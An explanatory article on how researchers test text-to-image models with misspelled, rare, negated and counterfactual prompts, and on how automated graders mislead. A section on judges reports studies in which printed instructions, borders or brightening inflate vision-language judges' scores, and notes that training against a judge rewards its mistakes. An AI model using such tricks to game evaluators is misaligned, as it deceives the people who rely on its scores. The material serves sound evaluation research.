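# Testing text-to-image models on unusual and out-of-distribution prompts

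## How a prompt becomes an image, and what makes a prompt unusual

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on pictures paired with captions, but users' prompts may contain typing errors, regional words, invented names, instructions about what to leave out, or scenes that nobody has photographed. A prompt is out-of-distribution if it differs from the text in the model's training data in spelling, vocabulary, structure or the scene described. Researchers write such prompts to find out how far a model's abilities extend beyond ordinary captions.

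People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). ChatGPT Images 2.5, launched that September, is one of the leading systems of late 2026. Google's newest model is Nano Banana 3, which Alessio and Segaran announced on 8 December in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (2026). Its predecessor, Nano Banana 2.1, had reached the Google Pics app weeks earlier, as Gangwar reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026). Other recent models include FLUX 3.1 Image and ByteDance's Seedream 5.5. FLUX 3.1 Image outscores Nano Banana 2.1 in third-party rankings, according to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). Seedream 5.5 placed 11th, the highest of any Chinese model, in the late-November user vote that IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) covered.

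### From words to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In an example from *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the prompt "a red cube" becomes "a", "red", "cu" and "be". The tokenizer splits words that are not on the list into pieces. Spingarn and colleagues estimate that the tokenizer of T5, a common text encoder, splits about 32% of the words in the captions of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Different words can even share all their pieces. For example, "housework" and "workhouse" both contain the tokens "house" and "work", but in different orders. A spelling mistake that a human reader barely notices can also replace a word's usual tokens with quite different ones, which gives the model a different input.

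The text encoder, a neural network, then turns the tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It processes the tokens together, so each vector encodes a token's meaning, its position and information about its neighbours. The vector for "cube" therefore differs between "a red cube" and "an ice cube".

Three families of text encoder matter for research on unusual prompts. The first, CLIP, was trained on images paired with captions so that a picture and its caption would receive similar vectors. Its text half is small, at about 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). T5 is a language model trained on text alone, and its largest version has about 11 billion parameters. The newest image models often use a general-purpose large language model, such as Mistral or Qwen. Some systems combine encoders, such as Stable Diffusion 3 from 2024, which uses T5 and two versions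 of CLIP.

The case for language models goes back to Google's Imagen. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that text-only collections are far larger than collections of captioned images and expose an encoder to a much wider range of language. They compared T5 with CLIP and found that the two performed about equally on COCO captions. But on DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately difficult prompts they assembled, some from earlier work and Reddit, human raters preferred the images made with T5 for both their match to the prompt and their quality.

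Developers usually take the encoder ready-made and freeze it, meaning that its parameters stay fixed while the image model trains. One consequence is that a text-to-image model has two histories with language. The encoder may have processed an obscure animal's name thousands of times in books and web pages, while the image model has met it in three captions or none. The encoder can then supply a perfectly good vector that the image model has never learned to turn into a picture. (How much of the encoder's output image models use at all is a separate matter, which belongs with word order.)

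The encoder and image model are also becoming less distinct. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 has no separate text encoder and handles text tokens and image pixels in a single network, according to 快科技's Chinese news report *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026). Google built Nano Banana 2 on its general model Gemini 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*. Experiments that swap or edit the encoder's vectors have no obvious equivalent in a single-network system, so findings about encoders may not apply there.

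### From noise to picture

Most of the image models in this research work by diffusion, the gradual removal of noise. In training, the developers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and give the network the noisy version and the caption's vectors. The network estimates the clean picture, and training adjusts its parameters to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the original. To generate a new picture, a sampling program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the clean picture, the program removes part of the noise based on that estimate, and the two steps repeat until the image is finished.

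A random number generator produces the starting noise, and a number called the seed determines its output. The same model, settings, prompt and seed normally produce the same image. A new seed might give a cube seen from another corner, in a darker red, on a table instead of a plain background, so a single image is weak evidence of how a model handles a prompt. When Saharia and colleagues asked people to compare two models on DrawBench, they showed eight samples from each. A tester can also keep the seed fixed, change one word of the prompt, and attribute the change in the picture to that word.

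The network that removes the noise has usually been either a U-Net or a diffusion transformer. Imagen uses a U-Net, which compresses the picture to a coarse grid and then expands it again. At several of these resolutions, an operation called cross-attention lets each region of the picture draw on the token vectors, giving some tokens more weight than others. Imagen's first U-Net produces a 64-by-64-pixel image, which two more diffusion models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024. A diffusion transformer instead divides the picture into patches, represents each as a vector, and processes them with the same kind of network that underlies language models. In Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models, which use this design, patches and text tokens pass through shared attention layers, where each can influence the other. Much of the pre-2025 work on unusual prompts used Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which pair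 CLIP with a U-Net, so a weakness found in those models could come from either part.

Text steers the process more strongly with the help of a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, the developers randomly withhold the caption some of the time, for example in 10% of cases, so the network learns to estimate the noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation it makes both estimates, and the sampling program combines them:

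guided estimate = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The guidance weight is *w*. At *w* = 1 the formula returns the estimate with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. A weight of 8 moves the guided estimate to 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.0. Saharia and colleagues found that higher weights improved the match between image and text but gave oversaturated, unnatural pictures, because the predicted pixel values fell outside the range found in training images. They reduced this problem by rescaling the values at each step.

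The formula also suggests why guidance cannot make every unusual prompt work. If an unfamiliar word hardly changes the network's estimate, there is little difference to multiply. The picture then follows the learned prior, which is the model's tendency to draw things as they usually appear in its training data. If the word changes the estimate in the wrong direction, a higher weight makes the error worse.

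### Prompt rewriting

In many commercial products, a language model rephrases the user's prompt before the image model receives it, a step known as prompt rewriting. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the chat model that receives a request currently revises the prompt automatically, and the software returns the revised text along with the image. The documentation gives the example of a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt includes the sentence "The otter is wearing an orange scarf" and adds that both animals are cute and friendly.

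The original request was ambiguous because the scarf could equally belong to the cat. The rewriter removed this ambiguity before the image model began. Anyone using this product to study how image models handle ambiguous sentences would instead have measured how a language model interpreted the sentence.

Rewriting was already routine with DALL-E 3, an earlier OpenAI model. *Prompt transformation*, Microsoft's documentation for its hosted version, shows a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline rewritten as four sentences with a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and Mount Rainier. Microsoft, which retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, did not let customers switch rewriting off, and the same request could produce different rewritings. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports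 that adding an instruction not to revise the prompt had no effect. Another quotes OpenAI as saying that it rewrote prompts for safety and because more detailed prompts tend to give better images.

Rewriting has large effects on unusual prompts. A rewriter can correct a misspelling, replace a dialect word with a standard one, or turn an awkward negation into a plain description of what should be there. It can also do harm, for instance by "correcting" an invented word that the user meant. A test of a commercial product therefore measures the rewriter and the image model together, and a good score does not show that the image model could handle the prompts alone. Variation between rewritings also adds a second source of randomness besides the seed.

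To test the image model by itself, researchers mostly use open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without a rewriter. A recent example is FLUX 3 Image Klein, which has 5.6 billion parameters (Black Forest Labs, *FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). As a result, the cleanest experiments often test models that most people don't use. When a product returns the revised prompt, as OpenAI's does, testers can at least see what the rewriter changed.

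### What captions look like, and how prompts depart from them

Many training captions are text that web page makers attached to their pictures for search engines and screen readers, ranging from full descriptions to product names and strings of keywords. Others, like those in COCO, are short sentences that paid annotators wrote about a photograph, along the lines of "a man on a bench reading a newspaper". In recent years, developers have increasingly added captions written by vision-language models (language models that also accept images). These captions tend to be longer and to describe colours, positions and backgrounds explicitly.

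Captions mostly name what is visible. They seldom mention what is missing from a picture, because the list would be endless, and they mostly describe scenes that somebody could photograph or chose to draw. Web captions contain spelling mistakes and slang, but captions from a vision-language model contain very few. The move to machine-written captions may therefore make misspelled prompts more unusual for a text-to-image model and long, detailed sentences more familiar.

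A prompt can depart from this material at four levels, and "a red cube" can be altered at each of them:

- **Characters.** In "a red cbue" the intended word is plain to a human reader, but the tokens have changed.
- **Vocabulary.** "A red florp" contains a nonce word, an invented word with no dictionary meaning. Real words that are rare, or that only one region uses, belong at this level too.
- **Sentence structure.** "A cube that is not red" consists of common words, and the difficulty lies in how they combine.
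- **Scene.** "A red cube resting on a soap bubble" is easy to read and describes something that does not happen. It is a counterfactual prompt, one that asks for something contrary to how the world is.

The levels can overlap, and a prompt that looks strange to a person need not be unusual for a model. Imagen's published samples include a brain riding a rocketship towards the moon. Its training data probably did not include that picture, but surely included brains, rockets and moons. When a model's training data are private, it is hard to establish whether a particular prompt lies outside them. Controlled experiments can avoid this problem.

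DrawBench was an early attempt to cover several of these levels at once. Its 11 categories include misspelled prompts, rare words, spatial relations and unusual interactions between objects. Later tests can easily leave out the hardest prompts. When Spingarn and colleagues used DrawBench in 2026 on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein, they omitted the misspelled and rare-word categories because those models often failed on them. That was reasonable for a study of whether simplified encoder output works as well as the full version, but an average score over the remaining categories doesn't measure how well the models handle typing errors.

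### What a sensible model should do

People can't call an image wrong until they decide what the right one would have been, which depends on how the unusual wording affects the prompt's meaning.

Some edits to a prompt don't change its meaning. "A red cbue" and "a cube that is red" both mean the same as "a red cube", so all three prompts should produce an image of one red cube. The pixels may still differ, since changing the seed alone changes them. A fair test therefore compares any change in the images after an edit with the ordinary variation between seeds of the original prompt.

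When an edit changes a prompt's meaning, the picture should change to match. Spingarn and colleagues give the pair "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box", which use identical words for opposite arrangements. This standard is needed alongside the previous one because a model that ignored most of its prompt would be stable under misspellings and rephrasings, but would also draw the same picture for both of these prompts.

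A nonsense word has no single correct picture. An image of "a red florp" can't be marked wrong for its shape, but it fails if the object is blue. Researchers can still study whether the model draws similar things across seeds, whether the word's sound or spelling pushes the model towards something familiar, and whether the image still follows the rest of the prompt.

The form of an edit does not determine which standard applies. Changing one letter turns "cube" into "cute", a word with a different meaning, so a model that drew something cute and red would be following its instructions. "Chips" means one food in London and another in Chicago, so two different pictures can both be right. If a prompt asks for a shop sign that reads "COFEE", the misspelling is part of the request, so a model that corrected it would be making a mistake.

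## How the images are scored, and when the scores mislead

A study of unusual prompts can produce far more images than researchers could inspect one by one. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on prompts that rule something out, generated 211,200 images. Researchers therefore leave most of the scoring to software and collect human ratings for a sample as a check. The software makes mistakes, and some of the worst involve the strange pictures these prompts describe.

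### Scoring one image

The simplest measure still in wide use is CLIPScore. It compares the vectors that CLIP produces for the prompt and for the image. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

CLIPScore = (*t* · *v*) / (‖*t*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

Here *t* is the text vector, *v* is the image vector, *t* · *v* is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖*t*‖ and ‖*v*‖ are their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some versions multiply the result by a constant.

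CLIPScore is quick to compute, but it summarises the whole prompt in a single vector. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes such measures as bag-of-words matchers, which respond to the things a caption mentions but struggle with how those things relate to each other. CLIPScore may therefore barely distinguish a white box on a black box from a black box on a white one.

VQAScore uses a vision-language model instead. The scoring program gives the model the image and the question "Does this image show {prompt}? Answer in one word, Yes or No." Before a language model outputs a word, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and VQAScore is the probability of "Yes":

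VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

A score of 0.8 means the scoring model gave "Yes" a probability of 80%. It doesn't mean the image meets 80% of the prompt's requirements, and it doesn't show which requirement the image failed.

A checklist provides that clue. In the method of *TIFA* (2023), a language model breaks the prompt into questions with expected answers. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right:

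TIFA score = (answers that match the expected answers) / (number of questions)

For the prompt "three pink pigs", the questions might cover whether there are pigs, how many there are and what colour they are. An image of two pink pigs would then score 2/3.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) kept the checklist but replaced each right-or-wrong mark with the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Its method, Soft-TIFA, averages these probabilities in two ways. Suppose the three probabilities for the pigs are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The arithmetic mean is 0.67, which estimates the share of requirements the image meets. The geometric mean, the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, is 0.55. It falls towards zero when any requirement fails, so it estimates whether the image meets all of them.

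A model can score very differently on the two standards. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten requirements. When people graded images from eight models, the best result was 85.3% of individual requirements met but only 35.8% of prompts satisfied in full. The geometric mean isn't a success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 on it, while people accepted 31.0% of its images.

Many later checklists word every question so that the expected answer is "yes", which goes wrong when a prompt excludes something. Take "a cube that is not red" and the question "Is the cube red?" For a correct picture of a blue cube the model answers "no", and the checklist deducts marks. Ramos and colleagues have the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone, and give credit when the answers agree. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the rule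 is:

agreement = *p*(image) × *p*(caption) + (1 − *p*(image)) × (1 − *p*(caption))

Each *p* is the probability of "yes". If both are 0.05 for the blue cube, its score is 0.05 under the old rule and 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 under the agreement rule. Switching to the agreement rule raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of negated captions from 19% to 88%. A low checklist score on negated prompts can therefore be due to the checklist rather than the image model.

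A vision-language model (VLM) judge receives broader instructions, such as to rate an image out of ten or to choose the better of two and explain the choice. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into steps. For the prompt "Three dogs", a language model writes the question "How many dogs are in this image?", a VLM answers it, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. Because the question is open, it doesn't reveal the number in the prompt. When a judge compares two images, it may favour one position over the other. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and allows ties.

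Human ratings are the reference for all these measures, but they depend on the form that the raters fill in. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025), a test of regional English words, had three people rate how well each image matched a description, from 0 to 10. Kamath and colleagues instead had three people answer two yes-or-no questions, one about the match and one about image quality, so that they wouldn't mark a correct image wrong because it was ugly. All three gave the same label to 85.1% of the images.

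People agree less on harder prompts. Elfatairy and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 85% of images and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. On 600 images from negated and ordinary prompts, individual raters had a kappa of 0.656 when compared with the other two people who labelled the same image. Software can score higher than this when compared with the majority vote of three raters, because that vote varies less than one person's answer.

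### How well the measures track people

Ramos and colleagues compared many measures on the same collections of human ratings. The table gives Spearman rank correlations from two collections, GenAI-Bench and TIFA160. A value of 1 means the measure and the raters put the images in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Underlying model | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 |
|---|---|---|---|
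| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| VQAScore, 2024 version | CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| VQAScore, newer model | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| DynEval-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.78 |

DEPICT averages the agreement checklist with VQAScore. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model, DynEval-4B, on 250,000 examples of a much larger model's grading. CLIPScore is far behind on both collections. There is no overall winner among the other approaches, since VQAScore beats the checklist on GenAI-Bench but loses to it on TIFA160. Just replacing VQAScore's 2024 model with a newer one also improved it a good deal, so two papers that both report VQAScore may have used graders of quite different ability.

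These correlations mostly concern well-formed English prompts. They provide less assurance about images of invented animals or five-legged dogs.

### Measuring the effect of the wording

A low score for a misspelled prompt means little by itself, because the scene might be hard to draw from a correctly spelled prompt too. Researchers therefore use a paired design. They generate images from the original and the altered prompt, score both against the intended meaning, and compute the relative drop:

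relative drop = (original score − altered score) / original score

If images from the original prompt average 0.80 and images from the altered one average 0.56, the drop is 0.24 / 0.80, or 30%.

For the regional words, Zhou and colleagues scored both sets of images against the standard American prompt. Otherwise, the result would also have depended on whether the scoring model could interpret the regional word. Using one prompt for both sets makes sense only when the edit preserves the meaning; when it doesn't, researchers have to score each image against the meaning of its own prompt. Kamath and colleagues compared each image with the user's original prompt even when the image model had received a rewritten one, so a rewriter that changed the request could not also change the scoring standard.

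The relative drop doesn't show the starting level. A fall from 0.40 to 0.28 is also 30%, although the weaker model scored poorly before anyone altered the prompt. The result also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose one prompt's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and another's stays at 0.4. The two drops are 50% and 0%, which average 25%. Averaging the scores first gives a fall from 0.6 to 0.4, or 33%. Zhou and colleagues calculate the drop for each pair of prompts and then average over pairs.

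Chance is a larger problem when comparing two wordings of a prompt. If a model draws a scene correctly 70% of the time with either wording, a tester who generates one image from each has a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance of seeing the first succeed and the second fail, and could easily conclude that the second wording is worse. Using the same seed for both prompts usually makes the images more alike, but a harmless edit can still make a borderline image wrong. The measured success rate for each wording has a standard error of about 23 percentage points with four independent images, and about 5 points with 100.

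Averaging over many prompts also reduces the noise, so benchmarks need fewer seeds per prompt than a claim about a single prompt would, but some noise remains. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) ran 240 GenEval 2 prompts through one model with five different seeds. The Soft-TIFA geometric mean averaged 35.7, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between seeds. A difference of a point or two between single runs of this size could therefore be luck. Current papers often use four seeds. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), for instance, reports averages over four images per prompt and uses a single image only for quick checks during training.

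The score also depends on how researchers count the four images. Elfatairy and colleagues define image accuracy as the share of images that are fully correct, and prompt accuracy as the share of prompts for which at least one of four images is correct. If each image independently had a 30% chance of being correct, image accuracy would be 30% and prompt accuracy would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Image accuracy is more relevant to a user who takes whatever comes out, while prompt accuracy suits one who generates several images and keeps the best.

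Studies that set out to break a model often report an attack success rate instead of a relative drop:

attack success rate = (attempts in which the altered prompt makes the model fail) / (all attempts)

This figure depends on what counts as a failure and what counts as an attempt. Suppose each alteration of a prompt has a 10% chance of working. If researchers count every alteration separately, the rate is 10%. If they try ten alterations and count the prompt as broken when any of them works, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The rate also needs a baseline. A model that fails 30% of the time on the unaltered prompts will show a 30% "success rate" for an edit that does nothing at all. (Probabilistic robustness, a related measure, concerns how often random small edits leave the result intact.)

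### Three measures of the same drop

Zhou and colleagues calculated the relative drop with three measures, which makes it possible to see how much the choice matters. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, replacing one standard word with a regional synonym gave these drops:

| Prompts | Human ratings | VQAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, generally up to six words | 28.2% | 26.7% | 10.4% |
| Detailed, generally nine words or more | 14.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |

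The human ratings cover a 5% sample of the study's output, so small differences between the first two columns may not mean much. The gap to CLIPScore is too large to dismiss that way. Someone who had only CLIPScore would conclude that one regional word in a short prompt lowers the model's performance by a tenth, but human raters put the drop at more than a quarter.

A likely reason is that, in practice, CLIPScore is above zero even for an image and an unrelated sentence, because their vectors are still somewhat similar. If good matches scored 0.30 and unrelated pairs scored 0.20, even a model that failed on every altered prompt would show a drop of only 33%. Multiplying all scores by a constant would not change this percentage, because the constant cancels in the formula for the relative drop.

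The same reasoning applies to any grader that makes mistakes. If 80% of a model's images are correct before an edit and 56% are correct afterwards, the true relative drop is 30%. A grader that wrongly fails a fifth of the correct images would give scores of 64% and 44.8%, still a 30% drop. A grader that wrongly passes a fifth of the incorrect images would give 84% and 64.8%, a drop of only 23%. In a paired design, excessive strictness can therefore cancel out if it affects both sets of images equally, but leniency makes models look more robust than they are.

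Across the models in the study, the drops by VQAScore correlated at 0.968 with the drops by human rating, and those by CLIPScore at 0.924. These very high correlations are consistent with the table, because a correlation doesn't change if one measure's drops are all a third of their proper size. CLIPScore still orders the models by fragility much as people do. The correlations also describe averages over many images, in which the errors on single images largely cancel, whereas the 0.17 for CLIPScore on GenAI-Bench describes individual images. So CLIPScore can help identify which of several models an edit harms most, but it is a poor guide to how much it harms any of them. A 10% drop by CLIPScore in one paper is therefore not comparable with a 27% drop by VQAScore in another.

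### Judges and counterfactual images

A VLM judge has learned expectations that counterfactual images contradict. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly these expectations affect a model's answers about an image. They changed one countable feature of a familiar subject, such as giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They also added or removed stars on flags, pieces on chessboards and rows on game boards. People reviewed the generated images and rejected poor or debatable ones. Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, then answered neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

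All five models scored 100% on the unmodified pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and about three-quarters of their answers matched the usual fact about the subject instead of the picture. One of the seven tasks raised the average because it used optical illusions with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%, and the models scored 50.87%. Their mean accuracy on the other six tasks was about 11%, and on animals with an extra leg it was 2.12%.

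Several further experiments suggest that the errors come from the models' expectations rather than poor vision. A simple classifier trained on the output of the models' vision components identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so that output contained the information. Removing the background raised the models' accuracy by 21 points, presumably because they no longer recognised the subject so readily. Writing the brand's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped only slightly. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, showed a similar bias.

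Automatic grading mostly consists of yes-or-no questions, and models can get these wrong even though they are easier than counting. Vo and colleagues also asked questions like "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", and accuracy on the altered images was only 25.11%. The models usually answered "Yes" for an animal with five legs.

If a user asks for a dog with five legs and the image model draws one, a judge biased toward the usual number may count four and fail the correct image, making counterfactual performance look worse than it is. If the user asks for an ordinary dog and the model adds a fifth leg by mistake, the same judge may pass it. On counterfactual prompts, a judge may also make the opposite error and report a requested oddity that isn't in the image because the question mentions it. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) warns its judge not to "hallucinate success".

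The five models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But the problem persisted in July 2026, when *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compared original pictures with edited versions and again found the largest fall in accuracy on counting. In November 2026, *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) described a set of counterintuitive images for testing vision-language models. Many of the generated images did not match their captions, so five human experts checked the collection and removed the mismatches. Improvements in the best models also reach image grading slowly. Many benchmarks use open models with 8 to 38 billion parameters, partly because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, a company can change or withdraw a closed model, and others then can't reproduce the scores.

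In the most detailed check of such judges in 2026, Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight graders with human labels on their 600 images and varied how they asked the question. The best grader, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached a kappa of 0.482 when a single question covered the whole prompt. With a separate question for each object and requirement, it reached 0.743, above the 0.656 for individual people. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter version of the model to the 32-billion one added less than 0.05, so how researchers question a judge can matter more than its size.

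The wording of each question also mattered. For the prompt "a non-wooden bench", researchers can ask whether the bench is wooden and expect "no", or ask whether it is non-wooden and expect "yes". The second, negative wording lowered kappa for all eight graders, by between 0.013 and 0.188, with the largest drop for InternVL3.5-8B, from 0.690 to 0.502. So an experimenter who copies an odd phrase from the prompt into the grader's question may be testing the grader on the same difficulty as the image model, and then can't tell which of the two failed.

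### Images that earn undeserved marks

A judge can also respond to features that have nothing to do with the prompt. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, collected 500 images with human ratings and altered them without improving their match to the text. They brightened the images, added black borders, drew boxes around objects, or printed words on top. Eight vision-language models graded the images before and after these changes.

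Printing the full instruction on the image was the most dependable trick. It raised the average score from every judge in every category of image. The average score from LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, rose from 0.83 to 1.74 for pictures of animals. GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 1.64 with the printed instruction, and to 2.05 with boxes around the objects. GPT-4.1's scores changed less, rising 4% to 7% with the printed instruction. But some tricks backfired. Boxes, for example, lowered several judges' scores for illustrations.

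Hwang and colleagues summarised the results with an attack success rate, which counts a success whenever a trick raises the average score for one category of image. The tricks succeeded 67.65% of the time with GPT-4o and 64.71% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. These percentages match 23 and 22 successes out of 34, so the smaller model's apparent advantage comes from a single combination of trick and image category. The rate also counts a rise of 0.1% the same as a rise of 80%.

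Warning the judge to disregard superficial changes made little difference. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, black borders raised scores by 10.4% under the standard instructions and by 10.1% with the warning. Having the judge reason step by step reduced the increase to 7.4%. Comparing images in pairs didn't solve the problem either, because an image won more often after it was altered.

Image models sometimes add words to pictures unasked. If a model writes an unfamiliar word on a sign instead of drawing the thing it names, a judge could give it credit for the label. Brightening images alone raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by about 6%, so with a judge like that, a drop of a few per cent between two wordings of a prompt could come from a change in lighting. Lighting is much less likely to explain a drop of 30%.

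The risk grows when developers use a judge's scores to train an image model, because training then rewards whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. A common safeguard is to report scores from a second judge that wasn't used in training. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* pairs GenEval 2's usual Qwen judge with one from another developer, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. This helps if the two models have different weaknesses, but if both are biased toward answering that a dog has four legs, they can agree on the wrong count when an image shows a dog with more or fewer.

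### Benchmark drift

A grader that worked well when its benchmark came out can become unreliable as image models change. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and document it in GenEval, a popular set of 553 simple prompts from 2023. GenEval's grader uses an object detector to find the requested objects and CLIP to identify their colours. The detector was trained on COCO's photographs, which usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. When a newer image model draws a table differently, the detector may miss it.

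At its release, GenEval's grader matched human judgment on 83% of images. To find out how it was doing in 2025, Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human annotations of images from eight models. Some of the results, without prompt rewriting, were as follows:

| Model | GenEval's grader | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
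| FLUX.1 dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The automatic grader's scores were within about three points of the human raters' for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. That is a large error in a field where papers often report gains of two or three points. The grader also ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first. With rewritten prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's images, but the automatic score was 82.1%, which wrongly suggested that the model still had plenty of room to improve.

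In a 2026 audit, Mun and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.5, re-examine 227 images that GenEval's grader had failed. Their own method had produced the images by checking and revising each picture until it seemed to match the prompt. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of the images (83.7%) met the requirements, including all 16 failures on prompts for two objects, 32 of 36 on position and 35 of 41 on counting. The grader's stated reasons for failing images included a stop sign it could not find and a red apple it classified as pink.

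The audit's second opinion came from another model rather than from people, and a model with strong expectations could make its own mistakes about the blue carrots and orange giraffes in GenEval's prompts. The audit covered only images the grader had failed, so the 83.7% is not the grader's overall error rate, and the audit can't show how many bad images the grader passed. The much larger human study is stronger evidence, and its results agree with the audit's.

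Replacing the detector with a vision-language model slows this process but doesn't stop it. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three successive versions of the Qwen vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With each version, the scores matched people's judgments well for image models older than that version and less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because when the style of a picture is unfamiliar, a question about one object is easier to answer than a question about the whole scene. Detectors can also work well if researchers keep them up to date. Elfatairy and colleagues built a grader from recent detection, depth and image-text models that reached a kappa of 0.720 on their 600 images, higher than seven of the eight other graders. They had set some of its thresholds using 140 of those images, which probably gave it a slight advantage.

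Drift can distort a test of unusual wording even when a study reports only relative drops. If a grader wrongly rejects the same share of correct images before and after a prompt is edited, the error cancels out. But an odd prompt may also change the picture's style, for example from a photograph to a cartoon, and Marjit and colleagues note that detector-based graders often fail on artistic styles that are rare in their training data. The grader would then reject more correct images after the edit, making the drop look larger than it was.

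Prompts can also become less useful over time. Once a benchmark is public, developers may tune their models to its prompts, deliberately or not, and prompts that were unusual when written may appear in later training data. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by continually generating new prompts from a large set of subjects, settings and constraints. Average scores from different prompts aren't directly comparable, so their system shows a judge two models' images for the same prompt and updates a ranking after each batch of comparisons, much as a chess rating changes after a match.

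## Misspelled prompts and altered characters

A typing error is one of the smallest possible changes to a prompt, and it usually doesn't change the meaning. Most people who read "tcennis rpacket" soon work out that it means a tennis racket. Text-to-image models have difficulty with such errors, starting with the tokenizer.

### How one letter changes the tokens

Suppose that a tokenizer's list contains the words "tennis", "racket" and "packet", a few shorter pieces such as "cen" and "nis", and every single letter. Suppose also that the tokenizer works from left to right and always takes the longest piece that fits. (This is a simplified illustration. Real lists have tens of thousands of entries, and real tokenizers choose between possible splits in more complicated ways.)

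| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| tennis racket | "tennis", "racket" |
| tcennis racket | "t", "cen", "nis", "racket" |
| tcennis rpacket | "t", "cen", "nis", "r", "packet" |

Each typo adds one letter, but the last version shares no tokens with the first. The encoder receives each token as a number, its index in the vocabulary, and these numbers don't show that "racket" and "packet" share five letters. The second typo also introduces a familiar word with the wrong meaning, so a picture of a packet would be an understandable mistake. Two tokens have also become five, which moves every later word in the prompt three places along.

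The encoder may still recover the right meaning of a misspelled word, because it processes the tokens together and its training text probably contained misspellings. Common ones like "recieve" appear so often on the web that an encoder can learn them much as it learns any other word. A random typo is more likely to produce a string the encoder hasn't seen.

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much changing a prompt's characters can alter the output of the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each COCO caption, a program searched for the most damaging changes of one or more characters. The average similarity between the original and altered captions' vectors fell to 56 after one change and 33 after two, on a scale where 100 means the vectors point the same way.

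### Encoders that read characters

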